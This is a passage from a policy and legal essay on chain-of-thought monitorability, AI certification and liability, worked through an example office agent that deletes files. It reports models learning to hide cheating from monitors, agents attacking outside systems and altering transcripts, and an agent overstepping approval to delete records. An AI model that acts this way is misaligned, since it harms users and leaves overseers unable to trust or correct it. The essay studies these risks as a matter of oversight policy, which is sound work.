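Keeping training and inspection apart would help. Anthropic describes a way to do this with its own oversight. When an audit or a monitor finds a problem, Anthropic builds a simple separate test that reproduces it, uses that test to develop a fix, and takes the training data for the fix from a third source. It doesn't train the model against the original audit or monitor, so their later results can still be trusted. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company applied a similar idea when it resumed some high-risk training in 2026, modifying a new monitor so that the model would gain nothing from evading it.

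A certifier could follow the same pattern. If the office agent failed, the certifier would tell the supplier that the check often had no effect, but would withhold the transcripts that showed this and use new tests for the next attempt. There would still be some selection pressure, because a supplier that keeps changing the agent until it passes is selecting for whatever passes. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar evolutionary pressure when developers repeatedly adjust training in response to what a monitor finds.

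The certifier can reduce the harm further by basing the certificate on whether the agent acts differently when inspectors edit its conclusion about approval. A supplier that trains for the certificate would then have to make the agent's actions depend on the text, which is what the certificate is supposed to guarantee, and would gain nothing by polishing the prose. The supplier could still cheat by training the agent to respond only to the edits that inspectors usually make, so inspectors would have to vary their edits.

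### What the proposals ask for

In the 2025 joint paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recommend steps for developers rather than legislation. They want developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer that found monitorability falling during training might go back to an earlier version of the model. One that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would explain the decision publicly.

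Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turn this into five disclosures, each covering one condition that monitoring depends on.

| Condition | What the developer would provide | What it would leave open for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs to write out complex reasoning | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for approved outsiders | Whether a check as simple as this one needs text |
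| People can read the reasoning | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Whether the text is true |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after later training | Whether the tests covered deletions |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | What it misses in real offices |
| Reading the reasoning helps the monitor | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning | Whether the check caused the action |

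Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company reported all five items, but each item had appeared in at least one company's reports, so asking for all five is realistic. The companies use different tests, which makes their figures hard to compare. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can't train for them. That makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but a certifier would need at least some tests in common. Otherwise, a weak model could look better than a strong one because its developer chose an easier measure.

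Supporters of disclosure hope that publicity will make developers reluctant to let monitorability fall. GPT-6 Astra is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism, including from US senator Chris Van Hollen, and released it. Google DeepMind has also reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still describes the reasoning as legible and informative. In both cases, disclosure informed the public but did not stop the decline.

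### The monitorability tax

Stronger measures may therefore be necessary. How strong they need to be depends on the cost of keeping reasoning readable, which *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, also from IAPS) calls the "monitorability tax". The paper defines this as the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, compared with the benefit to society.

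In an invented example, readable reasoning costs a developer €10 million a year in extra computing, saves it €4 million by exposing faults early, and saves everyone else €50 million in accidents. Society gains €44 million overall, but the developer loses €6 million. If the developer's own savings rose to €12 million, it would keep the reasoning readable without a law. If the cost rose to €60 million instead, a law requiring readable reasoning would do more harm than good.

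Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to keep reasoning readable: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic rules and international agreements. A voluntary agreement could work if keeping reasoning readable puts companies at only a small disadvantage, since a company would gain little by leaving. A larger disadvantage makes leaving more attractive, so governments would have to set rules, and one large enough to shift business abroad might call for a treaty. All three options need some way to verify that companies comply.

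Nobody has measured the monitorability tax well enough to choose between these options, so Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever its size. Developers would publish monitorability results. Governments would prepare the means of verification early, because they will have nothing to verify if they wait until readable reasoning has gone. Outside researchers would look for ways to monitor newer architectures in case the current ones disappear.

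### Accountability after an incident

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinise. It opens with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from several companies attacked outside systems. In one incident, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

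The office agent shows why accountability might suffer without readable reasoning. If the agent wrongly deletes a client's file, the fault may lie with the supplier, whose check didn't work, with an employee who falsely claimed to have approval, or with the office, which never updated its list of managers. A log of commands shows only that the agent deleted the file. Its reasoning might show that it looked up the list and found the name of somebody who left last year. An investigator would then know to check the list, and would have to, since the reasoning could be wrong.

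This is a good argument for keeping readable reasoning where it exists, but a weaker one for requiring it everywhere, because many of the same questions could be answered with better records of approvals and settings.

### Performance and foreign rivals

The most practical objection is that readable reasoning makes models slower, more expensive or less capable. Long chains of thought cost more to run, and developers have begun to shorten them. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training a version of gpt-oss to reason more briefly lowered its monitorability score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Another model scored the reasoning on completeness and clarity.

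Further training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths problems, it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor flags. When the researchers tried it on the small model that had learned to conceal its cheating, the share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

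These results suggest that the loss from shorter reasoning may be modest. They don't measure the loss from giving up architectures that reason without text, which a strict law would forbid. That loss could be much larger.

Foreign competition makes any such drawback harder to accept. If one country requires readable reasoning, developers elsewhere can drop it and may pull ahead. A government can partly address this by applying the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with the AI Act. That wouldn't cover models that foreign developers use only internally, or stop someone from downloading a model's weights and training the readable reasoning away. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI currently show users more of their models' reasoning than their American rivals do, so it isn't clear that a modest rule would put American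 companies at a disadvantage.

### Writing one architecture into law

A law that protects today's chains of thought could also block better safety methods. Korbak and colleagues, who want to preserve monitorability, warn that firm commitments to keep it in its present form might have this effect. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need written reasoning, but only until other tools offer similar insight.

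Lawmakers would also struggle to say which architectures to forbid. If they limited recurrent depth, a well-trained model under the limit might still do more hidden reasoning than a poorly trained one above it.

A better law would state what an inspector must be able to find out and let developers choose how to make that possible. For example, it could require that an outsider be able to predict unauthorised deletions with a stated accuracy, using text, internal states or anything else. Lawmakers could use the last of Davies and Bearman's disclosures to decide when to relax a rule about text. If monitors did as well without the reasoning as with it, the rule would no longer be adding much safety. But the text might have become useless, so lawmakers would also have to check that monitors were still catching most harmful behaviour.

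### Readable but wrong

A legal requirement might make people trust a model's written reasoning too much, and Korbak and colleagues caution against such a false sense of safety. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview doesn't seem able to reliably hide whatever step-by-step reasoning it does in text.

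Part of the evidence for that claim comes from a paraphrasing test. Researchers reword the model's chain of thought without changing its meaning, then check whether the model still solves the problem. If its performance drops, the exact wording may have carried a hidden code. Mythos Preview did just as well on maths problems with the paraphrased text, so it was apparently using the text's ordinary meaning. The test covered only maths, and it can't detect reasoning that never reached the text.

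Text can also mislead without any code or plan to deceive. A model's reasoning may be biased toward a convenient conclusion, and Davies and Bearman note that a monitor may accept such reasoning. Anthropic's review of security incidents involving its models found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, but also that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment so severe. The office agent could write that a file is "probably a duplicate" and delete the only copy, and its reasoning would still satisfy a readability law.

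A law should never treat readable reasoning as proof of safety. It could require developers to keep the reasoning available for inspection and to prove separately that the check works.

### Regulating only behaviour

Some would leave the reasoning text out of the law entirely. People already take responsibility for machines whose inner workings they don't understand, as long as they know how well the machines perform and how they fail. A limit on wrongful deletions applies whether or not a model writes out its reasoning. It also gives the supplier no reason to make the reasoning look good, because nobody is grading it.

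For the office agent this is probably right, because a certifier can run enough tests to support a useful limit. The case is weaker for catastrophic harms, because testing alone can't rule them out and reading the model's reasoning can reveal a danger before anything has happened. OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if the monitoring had been running.

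So a general duty to keep reasoning readable seems premature, but a narrower one is easier to defend. The EU's Code of Practice already lists readable reasoning as one measure a developer may choose. If a developer relies on it to argue that a severe risk is under control, a binding rule could require the developer to keep the reasoning readable, show that no grader rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, and report any accident. The office agent's supplier could still abandon readable reasoning as long as the agent kept passing its deletion tests, but it would then need other evidence for any claim that the check is what protects the records.

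## What legal weight could a certificate carry?

A certificate has only the legal force that a statute, contract or court gives it, and that force can vary widely.

| Possible effect | What it would mean for the office agent | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | The supplier can't sell the agent without a certificate | Not for an agent like this one |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators assume the agent meets the law until someone shows otherwise | In the EU, for products that follow certain official standards |
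| Defence to liability | Some lawsuits against the supplier fail, or become harder to win | Only where a statute creates it |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court weighs the certificate along with everything else | Yes, in claims about carelessness |
| Publicity | The supplier can advertise the certificate | Yes, if the advertising is accurate |

In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the European Commission's request, can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act extends this presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The presumption helps a company deal with regulators, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing. Companies can't yet rely on it for a safety check inside a model's reasoning, because no standard describes how to test one.

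### Twenty hours or 1,200

US medical device law shows how much a certificate's effect can depend on the review behind it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had two main routes to market for the riskiest devices. For full premarket approval, it spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and reviewed the device's design, manufacture and labelling. For the lighter route, 510(k) clearance, it spent about 20 hours and checked whether the new device was substantially equivalent to an older one.

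Where federal safety requirements apply to a medical device, a 1976 law bars states from imposing different or additional ones. Medtronic, a manufacturer, argued that the ban also blocked patients' lawsuits under state law, because a jury that finds a design unsafe is in effect setting a requirement.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over the design of a pacemaker wire after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the wire only through its lighter review route, which was "focused on equivalence, not safety". It had never required a particular design, so a jury's verdict on the design couldn't conflict with a federal requirement.

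The result was different in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A balloon catheter with full premarket approval had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court ruled that the approval blocked the Riegels' state-law claims that the catheter's design and labelling were unsafe.

Both the depth of the review and its consequences mattered. After full approval, a manufacturer can't change anything that affects safety without the FDA's permission, so the approved design becomes a federal requirement. The protection is limited, since patients can still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

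Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the person a device has hurt but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Congress passed the law because devices were injuring people and gave no sign that it meant to take away injured patients' right to sue. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote that even thorough regulation can miss a device's problems.

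No US statute gives an AI certificate this effect, so the office agent's supplier would need Congress to pass a similar clause. The case for one would be weaker than it was for catheters. An applicant for full FDA approval must submit a complete statement of the device's components and the principles on which it works, and nobody can yet write such a statement for a check inside a model's reasoning.

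Updates would create a further problem if a certifier only compared each new version of the agent with the last one, which is close to how 510(k) clearance works. If the check never worked in the old version, a new version whose check also doesn't work can still pass. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the lighter 510(k) route and fully approved 32. If both kinds of review protected AI suppliers from lawsuits, suppliers would have little reason to choose the more thorough one.

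### What the new EU directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

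The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The office agent's supplier is therefore a manufacturer. If the fault lies in a model that another company developed, that company can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Data used for work are excluded, even if somebody also uses them privately, so the office's client records aren't covered. If the agent also deleted an employee's family photos from the same computer, the employee could claim for them, unless a free backup existed.

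### Getting hidden reasoning into court

Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In the case of the lost photos, that could include the agent's raw chain of thought, the certifier's test results and the training records. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. This would help when a chain of thought is tens of thousands of tokens long, or when only the supplier's decoder can translate the latent states.

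If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it must disclose, the court presumes that the product is defective. But the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a supplier that never stored the agent's reasoning may have nothing to disclose. The same presumption applies if a product lacks logging that the law requires. A law that required suppliers to log the reasoning before each permanent deletion would therefore make the presumption apply in many of these cases.

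Suppliers would also need to keep the logs for as long as they could be sued. A person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can usually sue until ten years after the product went on sale. A supplier that destroyed its sealed chains of thought after two years would lose some of the evidence it needed to defend itself.

Normally the claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect, the link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. So the employee wouldn't have to prove whether the agent skipped its check or ran it and ignored the result.

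The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to understand its own model. It might show, by editing the agent's reasoning and rerunning it, that the check reliably prevents such deletions, and produce a log showing that another program deleted the photos. A certificate alone would be much less persuasive, because it describes how the agent usually behaves, not what happened that day.

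### What compliance excuses

Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The directive has no corresponding presumption that a product is safe if it meets every requirement.

Compliance with a legal requirement excuses a manufacturer only if the requirement caused the defect. For instance, a law might require the agent to write out its check in a fixed format that leaves no room to mention that a backup has expired. The supplier could then blame the law for the lost photos. A supplier that followed a voluntary certifier's format couldn't use this defence, because no law required the format.

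A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. A model's supplier might argue that no one can find a faulty check in the model's hidden computation. That argument gets weaker as inspection methods improve, and the supplier's own ignorance is not enough. Countries can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

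Advertising the check could even make the supplier's position worse. Courts judge a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and take into account how the manufacturer presents it. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, they also consider any failure to prevent it. That rule would probably apply to a safety check sold separately, but not to an office agent, which has other purposes.

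The Product Liability Directive leaves negligence claims to national law. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Part of the debate is about harm that AI agents do during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The directive may not cover this harm, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

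### When the certifier is to blame

The directive does not make certifiers liable. Whether they have to pay compensation depends on national law, as a German patient found after she received faulty breast implants in 2008.

Elisabeth Schmitt's implants came from a French manufacturer that had secretly filled them with industrial silicone. By the time she sued, the manufacturer was insolvent. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German company the manufacturer had appointed to audit its quality system. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

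In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when they could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021.

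The EU has since tightened its medical device rules, which now require certifiers to make unannounced visits. An AI certifier would need a similar duty, because a supplier can replace a model far more easily than a factory can change its silicone. Without that duty, a certifier could test the office agent once, never check it again, and still say it had done its job.

Warning signs would be easier to define for AI than they were for implants. They could include a run of wrongful deletions, a sharp fall in how readable the agent's reasoning is, or a model whose signature doesn't match the certificate. A certifier that ignored one of these should be liable for the losses that followed. Making the certifier liable for every loss would go too far, since it would then be insuring the agent and would have to charge for that insurance.

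### Advertising the check

A supplier that advertises its agent's safety check must be able to support its claims, with or without a certificate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on general text, and the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence at the time.

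The supplier would need clean tests to advertise the office agent's failure rate. It would need to compare the agent with the check enabled and disabled before advertising the check itself. If it tested only English requests, it shouldn't make either claim to an office that works in Polish.

A certificate can mislead buyers. When the FDA cleared Medtronic's pacemaker wire, it warned the company that presenting the clearance as official approval would be misleading and illegal. A certifier that has tested only the agent's behaviour could likewise forbid the supplier from advertising "certified safe reasoning".

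### Is a chain of thought a confession?

Most crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and prosecutors often have to use indirect evidence to infer what a defendant was thinking. An agent's chain of thought can look like the direct evidence that prosecutors lack. If the office agent wrote "Nobody will miss this file, so I won't ask" before deleting it, a prosecutor would want to show the jury that sentence.

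It is less clear whose guilt the sentence would prove. An AI is not a legal person and has no state of mind in law, as Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. The sentence isn't a statement by the supplier either. It would be more useful as evidence of what the supplier knew, if its staff had read hundreds like it and done nothing.

Courts already use warnings this way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes a California case in which two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents of threatening or uncontrolled behaviour. The owner had ignored repeated warnings, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. A supplier that deliberately avoided reading its logs might not escape liability either, because prosecutors can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

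Convicting a company is still hard. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company. An employee assigned to supervise the office agent could likewise be charged instead of the company.

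A court should hesitate to treat a chain of thought as a confession. People who confess are usually describing their own reasons, against their own interests, whereas a model's text may not reflect what caused its action, and the model has nothing comparable to lose by writing it. Reassuring text deserves the same caution, because the supplier trained the agent to write about approval. The record may also be unreliable. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators of one incident found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts.

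But a court can have an agent's decision run again, which is impossible with a human defendant. If the supplier has kept the right version and the original files, an expert could give the agent the same request 200 times. Suppose it deletes the file in 120 runs but writes the damning sentence in only six of those. The sentence can't explain the other 114 deletions. If the agent stops deleting the file whenever the expert removes a passage about the missing approval, that passage is much better evidence of what went wrong.

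Slabe's proposal would make the agent's purpose less important. It would create an offence modelled on a British law under which a large company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company could defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions. A certificate could support that defence, especially if the certifier had tested for the kind of harm that occurred.

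Under strict liability, by contrast, a certificate would give the supplier no defence. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A certificate might still lower the supplier's insurance premium.

### A shield for certified developers

Some proposals would offer developers legal protection in exchange for certification. In a 2025 paper, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, proposed a similar exchange.

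This arrangement is attractive because it would give developers a strong reason to let outsiders examine their models. Private certifiers could also hire specialists and update their tests faster than most governments, and developers would know the requirements in advance. Justice Scalia's argument applies here too, since a jury would see the one office an agent ruined but not the thousands it had served well.

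However, developers would choose and pay their certifiers, as the implant manufacturer did, and might choose the most lenient. Lawsuits also reveal hidden failures, because courts can order disclosure, so a shield could stop the public from learning that a certified check doesn't work.

A complete shield would also weaken the supplier's reason to improve. At the certified limit, the 10,000 offices in the earlier example would together lose records about 365 times a year. If each loss costs €20,000, a supplier without a shield would owe €7.3 million a year and could save €3.65 million of that by halving the failure rate. With a complete shield, halving the rate would save the supplier nothing in compensation.

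A weaker form of protection would avoid most of these problems. A court could presume that a certified supplier had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person prove otherwise. The presumption would cover only the version and conditions named on the certificate, and a supplier that withheld failures from the certifier would lose it. For the office agent, the tests can at present support a claim about the failure rate but not the claim that the check causes that rate, so the presumption should cover only the failure rate.

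### Who pays for the deleted records?

Suppose the agent permanently deletes a set of client records while its certificate is valid, and rebuilding them costs the office €20,000. The office's first problem is that the deletion doesn't show that the certificate was wrong. The certificate allowed for a failure rate below one in 10,000 dangerous requests, and this may have been one of those failures.

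The Product Liability Directive doesn't help because the records were for work. The office has to rely mainly on its contract, which may cap the supplier's liability at, say, a year's fees. The directive bars such caps for the damage it covers, but here only national law restricts them. Other companies are also leaving losses with customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that clients who give an AI agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses.

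The client could claim against the office, which had a duty to look after the records. The certificate would help the office show that it had chosen the agent carefully, but it wouldn't excuse the office for failing to keep a backup.

| What happened | Who probably bears most of the loss | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed within the certified rate | The office or its insurer, unless the contract puts the loss on the supplier | Some evidence that the supplier and the office were careful |
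| The supplier had switched to an untested model | The supplier, if its contract promised the certified version | Proof of which version it should have used |
| The office had turned the agent's reasoning off | The office | Nothing, because its conditions no longer applied |
| The certifier had ignored reports of similar deletions | The supplier or the office, with a possible claim against the certifier | Evidence of what the certifier had undertaken to do |
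| The agent also deleted an employee's private photos | The supplier, under the directive, if the agent was defective | No defence |

In the first case, the office would probably pay for a failure it couldn't see and could prevent only by keeping backups. A better contract would make the supplier pay for failures within the certified rate, because only the supplier can improve the check. At one loss a day, this would add about €730 a year to each office's bill. A supplier that made its agent safer could charge less.
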